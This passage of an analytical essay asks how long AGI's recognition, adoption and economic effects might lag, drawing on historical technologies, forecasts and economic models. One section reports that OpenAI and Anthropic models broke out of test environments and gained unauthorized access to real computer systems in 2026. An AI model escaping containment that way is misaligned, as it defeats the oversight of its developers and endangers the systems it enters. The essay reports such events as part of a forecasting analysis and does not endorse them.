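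If each student in a group of three had acted as they would have alone, the chance that at least one would report the smoke would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. Only three groups in eight, or 38 percent, reported it. The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person tries to appear calm while checking on the others, and everyone takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

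Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works by letting people leave without embarrassment. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, because most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He thinks AGI will never have an equivalent.

Any impressive result can be explained as progress in AI or as evidence that the task requires less general intelligence than people thought. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mainly learned that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. Sceptics can explain each new result the same way.

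Experts cannot be relied on to give a warning either. Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, who both badly misjudged how close they were to their own achievements, and points out that everyone outside the leading project knows even less. He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One predicted that no program would score 80 or 90 percent on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems at the time scored 50 to 60 percent, and within a few months a paper reported a score of about 70 percent.

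Finally, leading researchers named signs that would convince them, but these would appear only once AGI existed or was about to. They wanted to see for themselves how to build it, find their own work easy, or be impressed by an AI's intelligence in conversation. Millions of people arguably had that last experience when ChatGPT came out, but the argument continued.

Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, rejected the comparison in a long reply (Grace 2021). She doubts that even real fire alarms work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks people usually accept a danger gradually, as evidence builds up and a few risk embarrassment by speaking early. In her view, fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it.

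### Autumn 2026 as a test

The events of 2026 give some evidence about who was right. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that the technology industry was obsessed with worry about AI, but that this worry "hardly registers in the White House and Congress". Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that by late July more than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies had signed a joint petition to the US government.

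The same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". That week the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on governments to put "cast-iron guarantees" in place before it was too late, according to Fortune (2026).

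This looks more like the gradual process Grace describes than like a room full of people ignoring smoke. Concern spread from employees to international officials within about seven months, and no single event made it respectable. The escapes and the resignation seem to have moved people most. Neither was a test of general intelligence, and both would have been alarming whether or not Astra was AGI.

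Yudkowsky was right that no sign would settle whether AGI had arrived. A model went from less than 1 percent to 99.9 percent on a test designed to expose the gap between AI and people, and the test's designers said this proved nothing about AGI. Yudkowsky also expected sceptics to switch to whatever AI still could not do. One of his examples was the objection that no AI was writing computer science papers. Nobody could make that objection by 2026, when AI was producing proofs faster than conferences could review them. Goertzel and Bach instead pointed to creativity and efficient learning as things AI still could not do.

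His forecast of what people would feel able to say was less accurate. He thought that shortly before the end it might become acceptable to suggest that AGI was ten or fifteen years away. Instead, the heads of very large companies were saying that it had arrived, and they suffered no obvious consequences. People with a product to sell, at least, were evidently less afraid of looking foolish than he thought.

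This test is incomplete because the essay describes the period just before AGI, and nobody knows whether 2026 was that period. Concern also did not lead people to stop. One insider told Fortune (2026) that more senior employees at AI companies tended to be more worried, but that the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A worried student in the smoke experiment only had to leave the room, whereas an AI company that stops has to expect its rivals to continue, even if everyone heard the alarm.

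### Systems that outsiders cannot test

Everyone arguing about Astra could use it, but the first AGI may be a system that only its developer can use. AI companies finish models well before they release them, and they do not release all of them.

GPT-4 is the best-documented example. Brockman told Stratechery that it finished training in about August 2022 and that OpenAI's staff saw at once that it would change the world. ChatGPT, which astonished the public that November, ran on an older model that the staff already found hard to take seriously. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after finishing it. The company's decision to wait accounts for most of the recognition lag for that model.

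The staff were much worse at predicting what people would do. OpenAI paid about 200 people to try ChatGPT before its release but still did not expect it to become so popular. People with access to an unreleased system may know what it can do long before anyone else without knowing how soon it will affect the world.

In August 2026 Anthropic described a model it called Model 2, which was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than in the company's previous major advance. Staff used it heavily for programming and generating data, and Anthropic had no plans to offer it to customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI also had an internal system more capable than Astra, the model it was calling AGI. In September it announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes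 problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to OpenAI, whose account AGI Society reports, the more capable system produced the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it.

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models far stronger than their public ones, citing more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell only limited products based on them, or stop training stronger ones. The employees are unnamed, and outsiders cannot check how much stronger the models are. But the sources were describing a danger to their own companies' business, so they are less likely than Huang to have exaggerated to increase sales.

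A company therefore has reasons to make bold claims about a model it sells and to say little about a better one it keeps for itself. If the first AGI is too dangerous to release, or more valuable as a private research tool, its developer might use it for months or years while the public argues about weaker systems.

An AI company would probably find it harder to hide AGI than the Wright brothers did to hide their aeroplane. The brothers stopped flying, but a company would want to use its system, and the results could reveal it. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement made it public that the company had something better. Thousands of people also work at AI companies, and some of them talk to reporters. The celebrity news site TMZ covered the employees' fears on the same day as Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release*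 (TMZ, 2026).

Outsiders could learn from rumours and results that a strong system existed, but not how general it was. A mathematical proof is evidence of ability in mathematics, but it does not show whether the same system could run a payroll department or plan a building. An independent tester would have to try the system on many kinds of work, and no law required a company to allow this. The forecasting site Metaculus would not record the event either, because it counts a general AI only after someone has announced it publicly.

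## Forecasts of the delay after AGI

Forecasters disagree by decades about how long after the first AGI its effects would appear. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect advanced AI to take decades to transform the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, expects it to take a few years at most. They disagree mainly about whether very capable AI could remove the obstacles that slowed the adoption of electricity and computers.

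### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to change a great deal. Their argument is about how quickly those changes will come. They divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list a measure and some obstacles for each stage.

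| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Building products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps its users | Making an ability reliable enough to sell |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the product, and safety |
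| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and customs |

A laboratory breakthrough directly affects only the top row. The lower stages also slow the upper ones, because developers learn what to fix by watching people use their products.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that most work where mistakes have serious consequences is more like driving than chess. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any person after only hours of games against itself. Self-driving cars, their main example, improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and improving the software. But each round had to be safe on real roads, so the process took more than two decades.

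Hospitals also have reason to be careful about adopting AI. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting sepsis that doctors were already treating. An AGI would presumably avoid that mistake, but hospitals would still want to see it work on their own patients before relying on it.

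Outside dangerous work, the main limit on AI adoption is how fast people and organisations change. In August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Organisations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, so an AI system may have to learn each workplace separately.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a large part of the economy could become automatable all at once. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. This changes which tasks are "economically valuable" and moves AGI further away. That has been true of past machines, which each did a few things, but it would be less true of a system that could learn the new tasks as quickly as people did.

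### What they have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities continue to improve rapidly. Many people became more sympathetic to their view when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never predicted a halt in AI progress.

They also separated deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that does not mean people use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. They also dismissed the figure of 100 million ChatGPT users in two months, because two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work.

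They were asked what the world would look like in 2027 and said it would be much like 2025. With a few weeks to go, that doesn't describe mathematicians' daily lives, but it fairly describes most people's.

The largest uncertainty in their forecast is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. They argue that it would not remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as laws or slow clinical trials. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk from July, made the same exception for self-improvement but still maintained that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

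In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), when they announced a new research organisation. They reported that expert reviewers had firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, which they took as a sign that AI cannot yet do open-ended AI research. They also emphasised that people can remove bottlenecks. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, governments and researchers can look for faster ways to test drugs. The length of the delay therefore depends partly on political choices, and a forecast of "decades" assumes that people will make them slowly.

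*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, disputes the comparison with electricity but accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's timing. It judges them "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Its main objection is that slow adoption results from how institutions work and does not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. It also suggests social media, search engines and smartphones as better comparisons, since they spread over years rather than decades. But those were mostly consumer products, and firms could use them without reorganising.

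The critique's better evidence comes from programming. *AI as Normal Technology* described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, which was reasonable in April 2025. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial from that year by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. By September 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, so a skilled occupation can change its methods in much less than a decade, at least at an AI company.

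### The case for a few years

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story about an AI company that uses AI to speed up its own research. The essay *Lab vs. Life* points out that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, develops in relative isolation in this story. The research hardly depends on customers. Large numbers of AI researchers monitor experiments and stop unpromising ones early, which frees computers for better ones.

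The company in the scenario starts selling a cheap version of its AI in July 2027. Over the following year, superintelligent AI designs and runs robot factories in special economic zones, where fewer rules apply. The scenario's crucial assumption about adoption is that the United States and China, each afraid of losing a race, let AI build a new economy alongside the old one, so ordinary firms do not have to reorganise quickly. Even with superintelligent AI, these changes would take longer than the scenario describes if a government applied its usual planning and safety rules.

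In December 2025 the scenario's team published a new forecasting model and moved its dates a few years later. The new model still forecasts what AI will be able to do rather than how soon people will use it. Kokotajlo's own expectations are again close to the original scenario. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate hosted by Patel (2026), he expected superintelligence in 2027 and gave a more than 50 percent chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. His opponent, the researcher Ege Erdil, put that chance at about 20 percent and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

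Tom Davidson's 2023 model for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to 100 percent. Its main result is about the years before AGI, although Sarma and colleagues describe the model as measuring the time from human-level AI to far more capable systems.

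Davidson measures the distance between the two points in "effective compute", the amount of computing used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much as the 20 percent system, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. He then works out how quickly developers could cover that distance:

- If people do all the research, effective compute in the largest training run grows about tenfold every two years. A 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold steps, so it takes about 8 years.
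- A more careful version of the same calculation, with additional bottlenecks, takes about 12 years.
- If the partly capable AI also speeds up research and raises the income available for training, the time falls to about 5 years.
- When the model runs many times with different plausible assumptions, the median is about 3 years. One run in ten takes less than 0.8 years, and one in ten takes more than 12.5.

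Davidson guesses that AI would go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year, mainly because AGI could multiply research effort more than tenfold.

### What "could readily" means

Davidson's model includes adoption only in part, through the word "readily". AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within one year if they made them a priority. For AI to "readily automate" a task, there must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does it.

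Davidson's model estimates the date when firms could switch to AI within a year. The estimate does not include that year or assume that any firm starts switching. Davidson states that the model ignores delays between developing and deploying AI. If every firm began at once and made the switch a priority, AI use would catch up with AI's abilities about a year after that date. Otherwise it would take longer, and the model does not estimate how much longer.

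The definition also rules out slow changes by assumption. If a hospital needed five years to safely hand a task over to AI, AI could not "readily" do that task, even if it already did it better than any doctor. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept all of Davidson's computing figures and still think AI will take decades to reach 100 percent.

The model also implies that faster AI development can lengthen the delay after AGI, even though every effect comes sooner. Davidson estimates that the 20 percent system could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. If firms need five years to achieve that gain and AI takes twelve years to go from 20 to 100 percent, the gain is obvious long before AGI exists. If AI takes three years instead, AGI arrives two years before firms have finished adapting to the 20 percent system.

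The three forecasts are often set against each other, but they measure different intervals.

| Forecast | From | To | Length | Assumption about adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | New AI methods | Transformed economy | Decades | People and organisations set the pace |
| *AI 2027* | AI that speeds up AI research | Superintelligence and a robot economy | One to two years | Governments exempt AI-run factories from many rules |
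| Davidson | AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could readily do 100% | Median of 3 years | A year would be enough, but nobody has to start |

### Could AGI do the adapting itself?

People had to redesign factories around the electric motor and offices around the computer. An AGI could, by definition, do much of the equivalent redesign itself. Sarma and colleagues summarise the argument that it would adapt to each organisation, solve its own deployment problems and learn on the job. *Lab vs. Life* adds that AI might adapt to existing jobs, so employers would not have to reorganise them first. Firms that delayed adopting AI might lose business to start-ups, or to companies that ignored the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws.

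Before AGI could handle an insurance company's claims, someone would have to find out how the staff decide difficult cases, since the manual never covers everything. AGI could read every old file in a day, but it might have to learn the unwritten part by watching people work. The economist Matt Clancy suggests that this could take as long as training a human apprentice. But the company would need to train only one system, which it could then copy a thousand times.

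Redesigning the process and writing the software could take days. Testing would take longer, because some mistakes show up only when a customer appeals. Managers would then have to agree to the change, perhaps including those whose departments would disappear. A regulator might also have to approve it, and even an excellent application prepared by AGI would have to wait until the regulator read it.

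If AGI were much cheaper than the staff it replaced, firms could also save far more by adopting it without changing their methods than they did with electricity. Energy was only a small part of a factory's costs, whereas Davidson notes that about half of the world's income goes to labour.

Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives reasons to doubt that this would happen quickly across the economy. Earlier software has already sped up many of the steps AI is good at, and regulation often causes the delays that remain. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the cost of not modernising is enormous and well known. In law and some other competitive fields, both sides may use AI to do more work against each other, with little benefit to anyone else.

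History cannot settle this dispute, because people did the adapting in every earlier case. The time spent designing new methods and teaching them to staff is the part of the delay most likely to shrink. Waits for permission, construction or a patient's recovery are less likely to shrink, because a shortage of skilled work is not their main cause.

### How much the slow steps matter

A simple formula shows how much a few slow steps can matter. If AI makes a share *a* of a project go *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

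overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

If AI did 80 percent of the work in a ten-year project 100 times faster, eight years of work would shrink to about one month, but the other two years would remain. The project would go about 4.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI would raise that speedup only to 5 times.

| Share of the work that goes 100 times faster | Overall speed-up | Length of a ten-year project |
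|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | about 5 years |
| 80% | 4.8 times | about 2 years 1 month |
| 95% | 16.8 times | about 7 months |
| 99% | 50 times | about 10 weeks |
| 100% | 100 times | about 5 weeks |

Automating the first 80 percent of the project makes it less than five times faster, while automating the last 20 percent makes it another 21 times faster. An economy could therefore look only moderately affected for years, then change abruptly once AI took over the remaining steps.

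That would happen only if AI could speed up the last steps as well as perform them. A robot can plant a field, but the crop still has to grow. If the last 20 percent of the project went three times faster instead of 100 times, the overall speed-up would be about 13 times and the project would take nine months. The definition also requires an AGI to do only most valuable work, not all of it, so people could still be doing the slowest steps long after an AGI exists.

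The formula can also give an estimate of the delay. If the changes that AGI requires would otherwise take 20 years, and AGI could do 80 percent of the work 100 times faster, the delay would be about four years. Nobody has measured the share of the work that AGI could speed up, but the delay would be about ten years if it were 50 percent and a little over one year if it were 95 percent.

### The debate over explosive growth

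Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated these bottlenecks in *The Great Inflection* in June 2023. Besiroglu asked what would happen to the economy if AI could do most or all of the tasks people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the annual rate of the past century, for at least ten years. That is about 20 percent a year instead of 2, which would fit about 90 years of ordinary growth into a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent.

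Clancy's argument used a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. The model assumes that inventing new technology requires completing every one of many tasks. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced workers retrain for the other half, twice as many people work on each remaining task, so invention goes twice as fast. But inventions also become harder to find. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year and each task needs 1 percent more work each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at about 2 percent.

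This would explain why a century of automation did not speed up growth. In the model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or if machines take over every task.

Besiroglu expected both. Past machines each automated a small part of production, and engineers had to design them one at a time. AI could take over many tasks at once, and companies can add computing power much faster than a country can add workers. He also thought Clancy's model was too strict, because more of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another. For example, engineers with unlimited computing could simulate a design before building it, or launch dozens of rockets at once instead of waiting a year between attempts.

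For this reason he thought AI could raise output tenfold or even a hundredfold while people still did 25 percent of tasks. The formula above allows at most a fourfold gain. The difference depends on whether the remaining tasks are strictly necessary, and neither of them had direct evidence about that for an economy with AGI.

Clancy replied that the obstacles would add up. He listed missing training data, scarce materials, building permits, professional licences, experiments that take time, and customers who want to deal with a person. No single obstacle would prevent explosive growth, but each would slow some part of the economy. The parts that AI transformed would become cheap and so make up a smaller share of total spending. Besiroglu agreed that many obstacles were plausible, and ended by calling any probability between 25 and 75 percent reasonable.

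Their probabilities are a poor guide to whether the effects would be visible, because they are for explosive growth, which is a very high standard. Clancy also expected AI to raise growth. If growth rose from 2 to 3 percent a year, he would easily win the argument, but economists could detect the change in about six years by the rough statistical test used earlier.

### Surveys of experts

A 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when they expected two milestones. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047, and for "full automation of labor" it was 2116. The 69-year gap between these dates is not necessarily the delay researchers expect.

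The survey's definitions do not support this. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every occupation. Both questions were about when automation would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it. The wording of the questions therefore explains at least part of the gap, and perhaps most of it. People who picture a whole occupation may think of difficulties that do not occur to them when they picture a single task. Some respondents may also have had slow adoption in mind despite the instructions.

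The answers are also unstable. A similar survey one year earlier gave 2060 and 2164, so the second date moved by 48 years. Both surveys are old by the standards of AI.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel of experts about AI's effects. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That implies large effects within fifteen years, but the forecast gives no date for AGI, so it doesn't show how much of that time would come after AGI.

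The same panel disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, appeared about a year after the institute published these forecasts.

Experts who underestimate what AI will be able to do do not necessarily underestimate its effects on society. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of the years up to 2026. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about its social effects mostly went in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has acknowledged. He is only one forecaster, but his record is a reason to give less weight to the part of any AGI forecast that predicts what follows.

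### What interest rates could show

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test in 2023 that relies on what investors do with their money. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then charge more, so real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation, should rise before the growth arrives. A standard formula in economics is

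real interest rate ≈ impatience + σ × expected growth in consumption.

Impatience is how strongly people prefer to have things sooner. σ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they become richer, and is often set to 1 for simplicity. At that value, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 20 percent would raise the real interest rate by 18 percentage points for as long as the boom lasted. Expecting a catastrophe would also raise rates, because people would have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that rates in early 2023 were too low for investors to be expecting either outcome within about 30 years.

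The test can detect an expected boom, but it cannot easily separate the date of AGI from the delay that follows. The rate on a 30-year bond is roughly the average of the yearly rates that investors expect over its term. Suppose investors are sure that AGI will arrive in five years and cause a ten-year boom with 20 percent growth.

| When the boom starts | Boom years within the bond's 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
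|---|---|---|
| As soon as AGI arrives | 10 | 6 points |
| 20 years after AGI | 5 | 3 points |
| 25 years after AGI or later | 0 | None |

A low rate therefore fits equally well with investors who think AGI is far away and those who expect it soon but agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that its effects will be delayed.

High interest rates would be ambiguous too, because heavy borrowing by companies building data centres or by governments with large deficits can push rates up even if nobody expects explosive growth. A moderate effect would be even harder to detect. If investors expected AGI to arrive in five years and add one percentage point to annual growth from then on, the 30-year rate would rise by only about 0.8 points, and ordinary changes in government borrowing could hide that rise.

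## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In this table, an empty cell means the event has not happened yet. "No date" means the event was too gradual, too small or too poorly recorded to be dated.

| First working system | Recognition lag | Action lag | Adoption lag | Effect lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for factories, 1882 | No dispute over whether it worked | No date | About 36 years (half of factory power) | About 37 years |
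| Aeroplane, December 1903 | 4 years 8 months | 4 years (small order), 8–10 years (heavy spending) | 11 years (armies), 54 years (most Atlantic travellers) | No date |
| Nuclear reactor, December 1942 | Negative: physicists accepted fission 4 years earlier | Negative: approval came 1.2 years earlier | About 31 years (3% of world electricity) | No date |
| Transistor, December 1947 | 7–9 months | Half a year (contract), 4 years (factory) | About 50 years (half of workers use a computer) | About 48 years |
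| Generative AI (GPT-2), February 2019 | About 4 years | Under 6 years | | |
| AI for research mathematics, by June 2026 | About 4 months | No date | No date | |
| AGI, date disputed | | | | |

In the historical cases, recognition and the first official action took less than five years, while the civilian uses in the table took between 31 and 54 years. Smaller markets could be much quicker. Transistor radios, for example, became common after about twelve years.

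### What sets the pace

People recognised a technology quickly when they agreed on a test, could repeat it, and had access to the evidence. Physicists had all three with fission, and so did mathematicians with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One missing condition was enough to prolong the arguments over the Wrights, who withheld their evidence, and over GPT-6 Astra, which anyone could try but which had no agreed test. An AGI that its developer kept in-house would lack all three conditions.

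The action lag depends mainly on whether one powerful buyer has a lot to gain or lose. France demanded tougher terms for the Wrights' aeroplane once its crisis with Germany had passed, although neither the machine nor the evidence for it had changed. Roosevelt funded an atomic bomb before anyone could prove it would work, because he feared that Germany would build one.

By this standard AGI looks more like the bomb than the aeroplane. Esposito and Zhang report that US private investment in AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025. Some of that money is a bet on AGI, so the action lag for building it is probably negative. But governments may well wait until AGI's effects are obvious before they retrain workers or rewrite tax laws, because no rival is threatening to do so first.

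Adoption and economic effects depend on how much users have to change, how long their old equipment lasts, and what the law allows. Factories were slow to switch to electric motors because their steam engines still worked, while offices could run generative AI on the computers they already had.

Self-driving cars show how long deployment can take when a technology also has to operate safely in public. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed one driving on a freeway outside Munich. He first rode in one of Google's in 2012. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. The law accounts for only part of that delay, since for most of those years the cars weren't good enough.

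Brooks thinks even software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, although copies cost almost nothing to make. His example is Linux, a free operating system that Linus Torvalds began in 1991 and that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. Generative AI has reached its users much faster. But Brooks is partly describing how long firms take to rebuild their business around new software, and most firms that use generative AI have not started that rebuilding.

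### How much the starting date matters

The computer's economic effects became visible 48 years after the transistor but only 24 years after the microprocessor. Esposito and Zhang date each technology at three stages, so technologies can be compared at the same stage. The last column adds the computer's delay from each stage to AI's date for that stage.

| Stage | Computing | Years until the productivity revival of 1995 | AI | Same delay for AI |
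|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | Microprocessor, 1971 | 24 | AlexNet, 2012 | 2036 |
| First usable product | Personal computers, 1977 | 18 | GPT-2, 2019 | 2037 |
| Mass standard | IBM PC, 1981 | 14 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2036 |

The three rows are really one estimate based on one earlier technology, because both technologies took six or seven years to get from breakthrough to product and about four more to become a mass standard. Their close agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Electricity, which took 37 years from Edison's first power stations and 23 from the Niagara power line, would put AI's effects later, in 2049 or 2042.

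Mixing the stages can give widely different answers. Adding the IBM PC's 14-year lag to AlexNet's date (2012) gives 2026, while adding the transistor's 48-year lag to ChatGPT's date (2022) gives 2070.

These dates are for AI in general and apply to AGI only if AGI is a later stage of the same technology, as the personal computer was of computing. In that case, an AGI that arrived in 2030 might affect the statistics about six years later, because firms would have been adapting since the 2010s. If AGI requires a different kind of reorganisation, the delay would be counted from 2030, and a delay of 14 to 24 years, as with the computer, would put the effects in 2044–2054. The surveys support the later dates, since few firms have reorganised so far. However, both calculations assume that firms adapt to AGI no faster than they adapted to computers.

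The end of the effect lag can be uncertain too. The revival in productivity suggests that the lag for computers ended in 1995, but Esposito and Zhang cite two studies of new kinds of work that disagree about that decade. In one, job titles added during the previous ten years rose from 3.8 percent of labour in 1990 to 11.4 percent in 2000. In the other, which used a different list of titles, new work fell from 8.2 to 4.4 percent of employment.

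### The missing failures

All four historical cases are technologies that succeeded. Brooks lists others that attracted great excitement but achieved little, including Hyperloop, a proposed system of very fast trains in tubes, whose developers have all shut down. A technology that never catches on has an endless adoption lag, so leaving out the failures makes the average wait look shorter than it was.

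This matters less for AGI than for most inventions. Hyperloop's developers never got a useful railway working, whereas an AGI can by definition do most economically valuable work. It could still fail commercially if it cost more than the people it replaced, or if governments banned it.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. The best-known cases probably overstate the usual delay, because economists write fewer famous papers about inventions that spread without any puzzle. David, for example, chose electricity because its slow start resembled the computer's. A larger sample helps with this bias but not with the first.

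### Fifteen technologies in 166 countries

The best-known large sample is in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average, and that the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

Nobody recorded when most of these technologies first reached each country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of later growth. They used measures such as the number of cars or the tonnage of steamships. After allowing for a country's income, their formula is roughly

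log of use = a constant for the country + a steady trend + β × ln(t − T),

where t is the current year, T is the year the technology arrived, and β sets how strongly the last term counts. That term grows quickly at first and then flattens. Five years after arrival, ln(t − T) is rising by about 0.2 a year, and after fifty years by only 0.02. If use is still slowing sharply, the technology must have arrived recently. If the curve has almost straightened out, it arrived long ago.

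Comin and Hobijn estimated the trend and β from American data, which they trusted most, and then looked for the arrival date that best fitted each other country's data. For steamships and motor ships, an earlier version of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Those dates are 25 to 171 years after the first American steamboat patent in 1788.

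The method gave an impossible result for almost a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, placing the technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. Comin and Hobijn discarded those along with the imprecise estimates and kept 836. The lags in these still vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one technology. In the 2008 version, the standard deviation was 39 years, against an average of 47 and a median of 35.

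Their lag also differs from the adoption lags in the table above because it ends when a technology arrives in a country, however few people use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) therefore estimates arrival separately from how intensively a country goes on to use the technology. The average lag also includes many poor countries that got most inventions late. A developer could offer AGI over the internet in nearly every country on the same day. The average lag would then be close to zero, even if hardly anyone had changed how they worked.

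#### Are the lags getting shorter?

In the 2008 version, the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption by a country was 4.3 years shorter for every decade later the technology was invented. Lags had been shortening for two centuries, at almost the same rate before and after 1950. This is evidence against Brooks, who told a reader that expecting shorter cycles was the mistake of thinking "this time is different".

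It is harder to say what that implies for AGI. Comin and Hobijn warn that the trend can't continue forever. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, an update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, puts the internet's average lag at six years, counting from 1983. If lags had kept falling from there by 4.3 years per decade, they would have reached zero for technologies invented around 1997.

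Fink and colleagues studied 31 technologies in 139 countries and estimated that the lag after invention shrinks by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention. Their equation gives a lag of about eight years for something invented in 2027. But it would have given about 18 years for solar power, which took 56, and between nine and ten for 4G mobile networks, which took two.

Part of the apparent speed-up comes from how Fink and colleagues chose their dates and measures. They start the count for solar power with a laboratory device, the Bell Labs solar cell of 1954, but start the count for 4G with its commercial launch in Norway in 2009. They measure solar power by the electricity it generates, and 4G by how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Counting 4G from its first laboratory version, and by users, would give a longer lag.

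The age of the technologies also affects the measured lags. The data on 4G end in 2023, only 14 years after its launch, so no country in the sample could show a 30-year lag. Recent inventions that are spreading slowly either have not reached many countries yet or are missing from the data. The long decline before 1950 suggests that lags have shortened, but data from the last few decades probably exaggerate how much.

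One finding does favour fast adoption of AI. In an earlier paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Comin and Hobijn found that how quickly a country adopted a technology depended heavily on whether it had already adopted the preceding ones. AI's predecessors are computers and the internet, which rich countries have nearly everywhere. Education, the type of government and openness to trade also affected the speed of adoption.

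### Crawford's argument from the steam engine

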